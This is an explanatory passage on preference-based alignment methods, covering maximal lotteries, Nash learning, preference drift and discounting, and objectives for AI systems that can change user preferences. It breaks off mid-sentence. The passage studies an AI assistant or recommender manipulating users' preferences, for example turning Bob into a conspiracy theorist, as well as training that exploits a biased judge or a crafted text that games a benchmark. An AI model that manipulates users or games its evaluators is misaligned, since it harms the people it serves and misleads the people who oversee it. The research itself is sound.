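Instead of choosing one answer, a policy can choose at random. Imagine a game between two players who each pick an answer without seeing the other's. A player's payoff is the percentage of people who prefer her answer minus the percentage who prefer her opponent's:

| | Opponent picks A | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player picks A | 0 | 40 | −20 |
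| Player picks B | −40 | 0 | 20 |
| Player picks C | 20 | −20 | 0 |

One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game. A player who always picks the same answer will lose to an opponent who knows this. Suppose she instead picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. She can't lose on average if her expected payoff is zero against each answer:

- against A: −40b + 20c = 0, so c = 2b
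- against B: 40a − 20c = 0, so c = 2a
- against C: −20a + 20b = 0, so a = b.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so a = ¼, b = ¼ and c = ½. This is the maximal lottery, which both players choose at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Against A, for example, it wins ¼ × 50% + ¼ × 30% + ½ × 60% = 50% of the time. Always giving A, which the reward model scores highest, wins only 40% of the time against C.

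If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. Exact copies of an answer share its probability and don't otherwise affect the lottery. Near-copies can still cause abrupt changes. If 51% prefer a new wording of C to the old one, and both do equally well against A and B, the new wording takes all of C's ½ probability.

### Learning the lottery by self-play

A language model has too many possible responses to write out the game as a table. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, approximates the equilibrium by training. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Unlike a reward model, it can represent cycles. They then look for a policy π whose responses do as well as possible against the policy that is hardest for it to beat,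 with a KL penalty of weight τ that keeps both policies close to the reference policy π₀. The solution satisfies

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(m(y) / 2τ) / Z,

where m(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π minus the probability that it loses, and Z is the usual scaling factor. This looks like the best KL-regularised policy for a reward m, except that m depends on π. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, the solution gives them 37%, 24% and 39% of the time with τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.01 the figures are 27%, 23% and 50%, which is close to the maximal lottery.

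Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find the equilibrium of the game without the penalty by having one policy play against itself:

1. The policy produces several responses to a prompt.
2. A preference model compares each pair.
3. Each response receives a reward equal to the share of the others that it beats.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with high rewards more likely, and the process starts again.

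The proof that one player is enough uses the symmetry of the game. Two players that start with the same policy and update it in the same way face identical situations in every round and remain identical, so only one needs training.

The rewards change as the policy changes. When the policy mostly gives A, C wins most often, so training makes C more common. B then wins most often, and after that A. The latest policy can therefore be far from the equilibrium. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all T rounds. No other policy beats this average by a margin of more than 2/T times the total regret, measured against the best fixed policy. For common algorithms, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If a single reward function explains the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that maximises it, so dropping the reward function has no downside in principle.

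Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks. When they combined groups with different preferences to create cycles, self-play consistently found the equilibrium, while the reward-model approach always settled on a single option.

### A test on language models

Direct Nash optimisation applies the same idea to language models. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently tested its practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each of three rounds, the model being trained wrote five responses to every prompt, and GPT-4o wrote a sixth and scored all six from 0 to 6. The researchers paired high-scoring responses with clearly lower-scoring ones and trained on these pairs with DPO, using the current policy as the reference.

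These are the percentages of comparisons won against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge and a statistical correction for length:

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct Nash optimisation, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Larger model from the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

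The gains are large, but GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge. Average answer length grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. Each configuration was trained only once. In separate tests, removing GPT-4o's responses, removing pairs from earlier rounds, and learning only from pairs in which GPT-4o's response won each lowered the result by 6 to 10 percentage points. Changing the number of responses per prompt made little difference.

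The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles, because scores from 0 to 6 cannot form one. The training pairs for a given prompt and round were therefore always transitive. The final model is a single policy from the last round, whereas the convergence theorem concerns an average over rounds. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the practical method doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees. The improvement may come mainly from repeatedly collecting judgements on the model's latest responses, which would also help a method based on rewards.

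### Four developments from 2026

Koriyama and Liang object that an equilibrium against the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose gradual refinement instead. Given a current response x, their method draws a new response y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. Repeating this step forms a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. The method uses the long-run frequencies as its policy.

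Suppose U is the log odds that people prefer y to x, and the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often. After one step, the policy gives them 38%, 29% and 33% of the time. In the long run, the frequencies are 37%, 29% and 34%. A remains more frequent than C, unlike in the maximal lottery. Koriyama and Liang prove that if preferences are close to transitive, the first step approximately matches ordinary training on a reward, and the second captures most of the effect of cycles. They show that Nash learning behaves the same way, so two rounds of training may be enough for either method.

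In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees that move before responding. With the ten people's preferences, the follower would answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. Randomising no longer protects the leader, because the follower sees which answer was drawn. The leader should choose A or C, since each loses to its best reply by 60% to 40%, whereas B loses by 70% to 30%. This order of play suits a chatbot that revises its first answer, although repeated revision could cycle through the three answers forever.

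Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use such a game to look for errors in the preference model. The leader writes a response, and the follower writes an alternative on which an ensemble of preference models disagrees as much as possible. The leader learns to write responses that leave little room for disagreement. With a KL penalty for both players, the follower's best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(disagreement / τ), where τ is the weight of the follower's penalty. In small experiments, the trained players more often found comparisons on which the ensemble reversed a simulated human's preference. Developers could then have people label these comparisons.

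Zhang and colleagues extend David Blackwell's work on games with several payoffs to preferences judged on several criteria. Suppose a short answer always wins on clarity and a long one always wins on completeness. A policy that gives each half the time wins at least 25% of comparisons on each criterion, whatever the opponent does, and no policy can guarantee more on both. But if the opponent has to commit first, the policy can copy it and win 50% on both. With a single criterion, the order of play doesn't matter, and the proof that one self-playing policy is enough depends on this.

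Their method, PROSPER, therefore maximises a policy's result on its worst criterion, against an opponent that pays a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For criterion k, that result is

−β log E[exp(−Pₖ(y′) / β)],

where Pₖ(y′) is the probability that the policy's response beats y′ on criterion k, and the average runs over responses y′ from the reference policy. It is the formula for effective reward that Hahami and colleagues use for pessimism, with win rates in place of rewards. Because the formula already contains the opponent's best reply, only one policy needs training.

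The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with checklists written for each prompt. These are its win rates on two benchmarks:

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 37.1% | 25.3% |
| Weighted sum of checklist scores | 42.5% | 41.4% | 17.2% |
| PROSPER with one overall judgement | 44.2% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| PROSPER with a fixed opponent | 47.6% | 51.2% | 33.6% |
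| Full PROSPER | 49.2% | 55.4% | 37.6% |

Separate criteria helped on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. The average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

**Splitting preferences.** Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the reward model and add a second part that represents cycles. The log-odds that people prefer y to y′ become

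r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′).

The cyclic part c depends on the positions of the two responses in an abstract space. In the simplest case, each response is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and c is proportional to the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows 120 degrees apart form a perfect cycle. The ten people's preferences split into rewards of 0.15 for A, 0 for C and −0.15 for B, plus a cyclic part of 0.55 that favours A over B, B over C and C over A. This cyclic part is larger than the gap between any two of the rewards.

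Huang and colleagues prove that a model with only the cyclic part cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, however large the cycle. Adding a reward solves this, because a high enough reward lets that response beat them all. Their training starts with the transitive part and gradually introduces the cyclic one. The combined model improved accuracy by 1.23 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, with a 2-billion-parameter network. The gain is small, as one would expect if most of the benchmark's comparisons fit a single ranking.

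### When extra support backfires

Under the maximal lottery, a response can become less likely because more people support it. Suppose the one person who ranks the answers C, B, A moves A up to second place, so that 80% now prefer A to B. Solving the game again gives A 20%, B 20% and C 60%. A's probability has fallen from 25% because its larger majority over B makes C more useful as a counter to A.

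*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) proves that Nash learning avoids lowering a response's probability when an annotator ranks it higher only if the KL weight τ is at least 1/8 for complete rankings without ties, or 3/8 for arbitrary preferences. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008. Using real rankings from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset, and reference probabilities from a language model, Holliday and colleagues found a case in which a response's probability fell from 59% to 45% when one annotator moved it up.

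DPO never fails in this way. It ranks responses by the Borda rule when every annotator supplies a complete ranking and the reference policy is uniform. With other reference policies, however, it can have a related fault, in which adding an annotator who ranks a response first makes that response less likely. In one case, the response's probability dropped from 87% to 27%.

CoVal has 1,399 sets of rankings, each with four responses and about 17 annotators. Among the sets where one annotator could noticeably change the result, Nash learning showed the first fault in about 5% with τ = 0.01 and in none with τ = 0.1. DPO with β = 0.1 showed the fault involving new annotators in roughly 14% to 20% of such sets.

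Nash learning can also produce different policies from the same two batches of data, depending on which it trains on first. In an extreme case, the policy almost always gave one response after training in one order and a different response after training in the reverse order. With τ = 0.01, at least 18% to 21% of all the CoVal sets could be split so that the order had a noticeable effect. In theory, DPO gives the same result in either order. Developers usually train models in several stages, so this order dependence may be a bigger practical drawback of Nash learning than the rarer loss of probability from extra support.

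### How much welfare can win rates lose?

Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of people value answer C at 0.6 and A at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0.9 and C at 0.1. The average value is 0.66 for A and 0.40 for C. But a majority prefers C, so the maximal lottery always gives C. The Borda rule also gives C when these are the only two answers.

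Halpern and colleagues describe results by Gölz and colleagues on how bad such losses can get. Each person values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η · gap), where η measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case compatible with the win rates. For large η, the results are as follows:

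| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Reward model without a KL penalty | At least about η, and at most of the order of η² |
| Maximal lottery | At most about η/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least about η/2 |

The maximal lottery therefore has the best possible guarantee, which still holds with a KL penalty if the lottery is compared only with policies that are no further from the reference policy than it is. But the guarantee is weak, because with η = 20 the lottery might achieve only about a tenth of the best average value. The more consistent people are, the less we can tell from their choices how strongly they prefer one response to another. With η = 20, someone picks the better response 99.8% of the time when the gap in value is 0.3, and almost 100% of the time when it is 0.9.

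Asking better questions can recover some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal the mix of preferences in a population under mild conditions. Asking people to pick the best of three responses also helps, and the time they take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel.

### If the preference model is wrong

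Game-theoretic methods replace a learned reward model with a learned preference model, which can be wrong for the same reasons. Suppose an AI judge gives the longer version of any answer a 60% chance of beating the shorter one, and the longer version does at least as well against everything else. The equilibrium contains only long versions, so solving the game exploits the bias as fully as maximising a reward would. Tsai and colleagues cite an extreme example of this kind of exploitation, in which a program that returned the same specially crafted text to every prompt achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

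The search by Formenti and colleagues can find some of these errors before training exploits them. But it relies on disagreement within an ensemble, and they acknowledge that the members may all agree on a wrong preference.

Random error can also distort the lottery. If only 25 of the judgements compare B with C, there is a 15% chance that C wins most of them, even though 60% of people prefer B. C would then seem to beat both of the others, and the lottery would give C every time instead of half the time. A KL penalty softens such jumps. Swamy and colleagues found that self-play coped well with randomly reversed preferences, with results similar to a reward model's.

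### Who should get a random answer?

A lottery may be a fair compromise if the ten people all have to share one policy. It treats their disagreement as real, and each of the three answers appears over many conversations. But it gives a person her favourite answer only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a policy that always gives A or always gives C. If the system knew each person's ranking, it could give everyone their favourite. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to learn individual preferences from a few comparisons, but they also mention the concern that personalised answers may reinforce people's existing views.

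A lottery is harder to justify for the patient choosing a treatment, because she will prefer one of the others to whichever treatment it picks. Someone could even charge her for each exchange as she goes round the cycle. Her preferences are cyclic because she counts the attributes on which each treatment is better but ignores how large the differences are. An assistant could point this out and ask how many extra years of life would make up for a given risk of death. If her answers give a consistent ranking, the assistant can maximise a reward function that represents it.

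## How should an estimate follow preferences that drift on their own?

Even consistent preferences can change over time. Drift is change that the AI did not cause, as when a reader tires of crime novels. Change that the AI does cause raises further problems. A system that ignores drift keeps acting on old preferences, while one that treats every new answer as a change of mind mostly responds to noise.

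### Has the person changed, or only the answer?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, such as time on the waiting list and number of dependants. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in a shuffled layout that made them hard to recognise. The 404 people in the results completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. They departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often when nearly all the facts favoured one patient.

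Answers can waver without any drift, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the researchers also looked for changes in the rule behind the answers. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Splitting the participants near the median on both measures gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What happened over time |
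|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the fact they found most important |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complex rule |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many facts in much the same way |
| Unstable | Changing | 153 | Shifted the weights of the facts considerably |

People in the third group seem to have followed a fixed rule but answered noisily. Those in the fourth may have been revising their views or answering carelessly. A neural network trained on one person's answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often in the fourth group than in the first. In three of four tests, its errors in the fourth group also became more frequent as more questions passed after training. Constant noise would not have that effect, so some of the change in answers probably reflected a real change in views.

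The study's measure of stability pools questions repeated within a session with questions repeated on different days. Separate figures would be more useful, because a contradiction within twenty minutes is almost certainly noise, and the frequency of such contradictions would show how much of the instability could be due to drift. Models fitted to only 60 answers also differ by chance. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same kind, measured this effect with a simulated judge who applied a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of this judge agreed on about 88% of comparisons, compared with about 80% for sessions of the same real person and 74% for different people. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person would therefore have appeared even if that person had been perfectly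 consistent.

Asking a third time better separates slips from lasting changes of mind. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, and someone answers yes one week and no the next. If one answer was a slip, it is equally likely to have been either one, so her third answer is as likely to be yes as no. If she has changed her mind for good, her third answer will be no. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six life-and-death dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and 241 of them answered a third time. Between the first two rounds, 14% of the ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. These changes generally did not last, and people who had reversed a judgement once were more likely to reverse it again. Less than a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking or talking about a dilemma.

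Survey researchers apply the same idea to correlations. If answers from neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.72, two rounds cannot show whether the question is unreliable or people have changed. Heise published a solution in 1969, which the software described in R Documentation's *heise* carries out. With three rounds, the reliability of the answers is

r₁₂ · r₂₃ / r₁₃.

If the first and third rounds also correlate at 0.72, reliability is 0.72 and opinions have not changed. If they correlate at only 0.65, reliability is 0.80, and true opinions correlate at 0.90 from one round to the next. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that such estimates can vary widely from sample to sample and can be badly biased if opinions change differently than assumed.

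In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) applied a related method to more than 500 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They found that most answers reflect dispositions people settled into before adulthood. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites conflicting evidence from panels that follow people for longer, in which attitudes do change after major life transitions. If both are right, many preferences stay stable for years and then change suddenly, which is harder to follow than slow, steady drift.

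### How fast to forget

A simple way to follow drift is to give older answers less weight. At each step, the system multiplies the weights of all earlier answers by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If yₜ is the answer at time t, the estimate is

(1 − γ) · (yₜ + γ · yₜ₋₁ + γ² · yₜ₋₂ + …).

Suppose each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, while the true preference rises by 0.02 per step. The variance due to noise is the sum of the squared weights:

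(1 − γ)² · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (1 − γ)² / (1 − γ²) = (1 − γ) / (1 + γ).

The weighted average age of the answers is γ / (1 − γ) steps, so the estimate lags behind the current preference by 0.02γ / (1 − γ). The typical error is the square root of the variance plus the squared lag:

| γ | Standard deviation due to noise | Lag | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
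| 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The best value of γ is about 0.89. Without discounting, extra data make the estimate worse, because a plain average of 100 answers lags by about 1 and one of 1,000 answers by about 10. Slower drift calls for a longer memory, but not in proportion. If the drift were eight times slower, the best memory would be about four times as long, with γ near 0.97.

The best γ also depends on the kind of drift. If each step of 0.02 is equally likely to go up or down, the steps partly cancel out and the best γ is 0.98, with a typical error of 0.14. Under steady drift, the same γ gives an error of almost 1. After a single sudden change, the estimate closes 90% of the gap in 22 steps with γ = 0.9 but needs 114 steps with γ = 0.98. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the same updating rule for an assistant's model of its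 user's values, with a learning rate equal to 1 − γ. Its simulated society goes through gradual drift and sudden shocks, and no single γ is best for both.

Discounting also estimates only present preferences. The bookshop that orders in January for a customer who will read in October needs to forecast what the customer will prefer then. If preferences drift by 0.02 per step, the estimate lags by a further 0.6 for an outcome 30 steps away, unless the shop can identify the trend and the trend continues.

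### Training on dated comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, build discounting into DPO. Their method, NS-DPO, requires a date for every comparison. It assumes a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards can change over time, and multiplies the usual loss for each pair by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where t is the date of the comparison and T is the present. The rest of DPO stays the same, so the extra cost is negligible.

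Ordinary regret is a poor measure of success here, because it compares the agent with the best fixed choice. Suppose a reader wants crime novels for 50 days and history for the next 50, and each suitable recommendation is worth 1. Any fixed choice earns 50, so a shop that always recommends crime has no regret by this standard. Dynamic regret instead compares each choice with the best one at that moment:

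Σₜ [rₜ(best option at time t) − rₜ(option chosen at time t)].

The shop that always recommends crime has a dynamic regret of 50, while one that takes five days to notice the change has a dynamic regret of 5.

Son and colleagues train a policy once on past data and then deploy it, so they bound only the regret at the present time T, which is one term of this sum. Their analysis splits the error into a learning part and a tracking part, much like the noise and lag above. Let B be a known limit on the total distance the true parameters move over T steps, d the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. With γ = 1 − √(B / dT), the regret is at most proportional to

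d · √B · n^(−1/4),

apart from logarithmic factors. If B is fixed, halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. But the proof assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per step, so under steady drift B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. It improves only if the total drift grows more slowly than √n. The proof also covers only a simple class of policies.

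The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and simulated drift. In one, a first reward model labelled the pairs up to a certain date and a second labelled the rest. When the switch came late and affected most pairs, NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignore dates, because it gives recent pairs more weight. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, the 20% of pairs that reflect the new preferences carry 65% of the weight. However, with this γ the 100 steps reduce noise only as much as 39 equally weighted steps would.

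In another experiment, the labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO reached over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for DPO, and adding the date to the prompt barely helped. When there was no drift, NS-DPO did as well as DPO. For a third dataset, however, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer would not know. A developer may not need an exact value, though, because in a small synthetic test every γ from 0.5 to 0.97 gave an accuracy above 80%.

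### Faster feedback

Retraining is a slow way to follow a person's changing preferences. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) analyses generative models as systems with several feedback loops, of which weight updates are the slowest. Some newer methods therefore handle changes within a conversation or update as feedback arrives.

In *Overcoming State Inertia*, Liao (2025) trains language models to give less weight to earlier turns of a conversation. A turn from k turns ago gets weight exp(−k/τ), equivalent to discounting with γ = exp(−1/τ). If the latest message closely resembles an earlier one, τ shrinks and earlier turns lose weight faster, because people often correct themselves in similar words ("I love X", then "I don't love X"). A related discount on the model's attention exempts the system prompt, including its safety guidelines. Liao admits that similarity is an imperfect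 sign of conflict. A user who merely repeats herself would also cause τ to shrink.

*ARF-RLHF* (2025) updates its scores continuously from user feedback. When the researchers gave negative feedback on some tasks, the scores for those tasks fell as intended, although at first the scores for similar tasks moved together. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general approach as fitting current preferences while penalising departures from earlier aligned policies. The penalty can keep a burst of new feedback from erasing safeguards, but it also slows correction of behaviour people no longer want.

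### When the newest answer is not the one to follow

In one of Liao's examples, a user says she loves spicy food and ten turns later mentions a stomach ache. The assistant should stop suggesting curry for now, but her taste has not changed. Next week the older statement will be the better guide, and faster forgetting would lose it. Liao's training data also label the reply that fits the current session as right and one based on the earlier history as wrong, so the method builds in the assumption that newer is better. Storing the stomach ache as a temporary condition would avoid the problem.

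A later judgement may deserve more weight because the person has learned something. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's advice immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip they had discussed. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 recorded conversations and gave 71 follow-up ratings. When their trust in the advice changed, it usually fell, and they attributed this to checking the results rather than to the passage of time. These people may have wanted the same thing throughout and discovered only later that the advice did not provide it. The sample is tiny, and the extension does not determine which rating is correct.

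Choices alone often cannot show which kind of change has occurred. Keswani and colleagues point out that the participants who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them, or may just have been tired. An AI should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. Even then, someone may have to decide whether to follow a person's earlier preferences or their later ones.

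Asking the same question again is often better than updating faster. Suppose a person has long preferred A to B, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and has a 2% chance of having really changed her mind since the last question. She now answers B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has changed her mind is

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16%.

The assistant could respond in several ways:

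| Response | Chance of acting on the wrong preference |
|---|---|
| Switch to B at once | 84% |
| Keep to A | 16% |
| Ask once more and switch if she says B again | 10% |
| Ask twice more and switch if she says B both times | 4% |

Whether to ask the extra questions depends on the stakes. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey may be good enough for choosing between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, but not for deciding who gets a kidney. They advise repeating difficult questions at different times. The spacing matters because the calculation assumes independent errors, and a person in a bad mood may well repeat the same wrong answer if asked again that afternoon.

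## Which preferences count when the AI itself can change them?

An assistant that suspects a user has changed their mind can ask again, but the answer does less to settle which preference to follow if the assistant caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than reminding her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

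### A decision process with changing rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ(s, a). Here θ stands for everything about the person that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The transition probabilities

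T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

cover both the world and the person, so the AI's actions can change θ. The result is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or do nothing, after which he has his original preferences. These are the rewards for one step:

| Judged by | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
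|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's altered preferences | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies whatever state Bob is in. The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and the altered Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them. Under the first row, the best policy is never to show them, and under the second, it is always to show them. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. More data cannot remove the ambiguity, because the example already assumes the AI knows both rows exactly.

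The obvious approach is to judge each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20, while showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. An AI that looks more than two steps ahead will therefore change Bob's preferences.

### Eight objectives

Let rₜ(θ) be the reward of step t as judged by preferences θ, and let the task last H steps. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on Bob's case and several others. In one of the other cases, which they adapt from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life.

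| Objective | What the AI maximises | Bob, starting with his original preferences | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Alters him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | Alters him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) · rₜ(θ) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
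| Constrained | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the course of θ unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | Σ rₜ(φ) for one chosen φ | Depends on φ | Depends on φ |
| ParetoUD | No sum; two conditions explained below | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, on the grounds that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly maximise the sum of these scores. But the sum combines scores from different versions of the person, and maximising it can go against what every version prefers. Suppose inaction scores 5 and influence 0 under the original preferences, and 25 and 20 under the altered ones. Both sets of preferences rank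 inaction higher. Yet over three steps inaction earns only 15, while two steps of influence followed by inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI changes the person only because scores are higher under the altered preferences.

A defender might reply that Bob's −100 is too small. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score should grow with the number of steps at stake. Carroll and colleagues answer that the altered Bob could then raise his scores too, and the escalation would never end.

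Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often understand an experience better once it is over, but it ignores every objection they had beforehand. Under this objective, altering Bob earns more reward than inaction even in a single step, because the altered Bob scores that step at 100 and the unaltered Bob scores inaction at 10. RLHF is similar because labellers judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. In Derek's case, the AI encourages him at every step except the last, when it stops so that he judges his time as a poet by his old ambition.

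Initial reward is meant to remove the AI's motive to influence a person by ignoring whatever the person comes to want later. A developer who learns a user's reward model once and then optimises it over long conversations does something similar. One failure is lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI will keep him one, and will pull him back if he changes his mind. Retraining the reward model now and then may not help, because Bob will repeat that he wants more conspiracy theories.

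Derek's case shows a less obvious failure. His initial preferences put a high value on being a poet, so the AI encourages him, but living as a poet makes him prefer not to be one. He then scores each step at −10 for as long as the encouragement lasts. The change in his preferences is a side effect of the outcome his initial preferences favour, not something the AI aimed for, and his later misery could be arbitrarily large.

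The natural-shift objective weights each θ by the probability it would have if the AI did nothing, which lets people mature at their own pace. It fails for Derek, who would keep his ambition if left alone, and it does not reward helping people develop further than they would on their own. The constrained objective maximises real-time reward but forbids the AI from changing the probabilities of how θ evolves. This excludes influence, but in most of the examples it leaves the AI with nothing to do.

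A myopic agent considers only the reward from the current step, so it has no incentive to create preferences that would increase its later reward. Derek still becomes a poet with such an agent, because his ambition makes the first step rewarding.

Privileged reward means choosing one φ as correct, such as what the person would want if she knew more and thought faster. The result depends on that choice, and optimising even a well-chosen φ can lead the person away from it, as pursuing Derek's ambition leads him away from that ambition.

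Carroll and colleagues admit that they make several simplifying assumptions to match real training methods to these objectives. For example, RLHF resembles the final reward objective if each word counts as one step, but the myopic reward objective if each full reply counts as one step.

### Why neither short nor long horizons remove influence

Some researchers have recommended short horizons to prevent influence, and others have recommended long ones. Carroll and colleagues find that both views are partly right. They define a policy as influencing a person if it changes the probability of any path θ could take, compared with a policy of doing nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

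A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also leaves more time for the gains from influence to exceed any reward lost in achieving it. For deterministic processes with finitely many states, two possible values of θ and an irreversible change between them, Carroll and colleagues prove that maximising real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough, provided the altered preferences allow a higher average reward per step than the original ones could. This is because a gain that recurs at every step eventually outweighs any one-off loss.

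Shortening the horizon removes these opportunities, but it also makes the system ignore the long-term costs of influence. Clickbait raises engagement now but erodes trust later, so a myopic recommender will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also let the recommender learn how to addict its users.

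One of their numerical examples includes all of these effects. Inaction earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time:

| Horizon | Is influence optimal? |
|---|---|
| 1 step | No, the AI cannot yet change θ |
| 2 to 5 steps | No, it has not recovered its cost |
| 6 to 15 steps | Yes |
| 16 steps or more | No, its later losses outweigh the gains |

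In a more contrived example, influence gives a reward of 1 at every step, while inaction gives almost no reward at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

Developers may not know what horizon they are using. In 2016, YouTube picked each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. That prediction depends on the later recommendations, so the choice is less myopic than it looks. Repeatedly retraining the predictor on the latest system's behaviour is a standard method for solving long-horizon problems. With accurate enough predictions, it converges to a policy that plans for the whole session.

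### Changes that every version of the person accepts

ParetoUD, the objective that Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence but only if nobody loses by it, counting each version of the person separately. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let V_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π as judged by θ throughout. The policy must meet two conditions:

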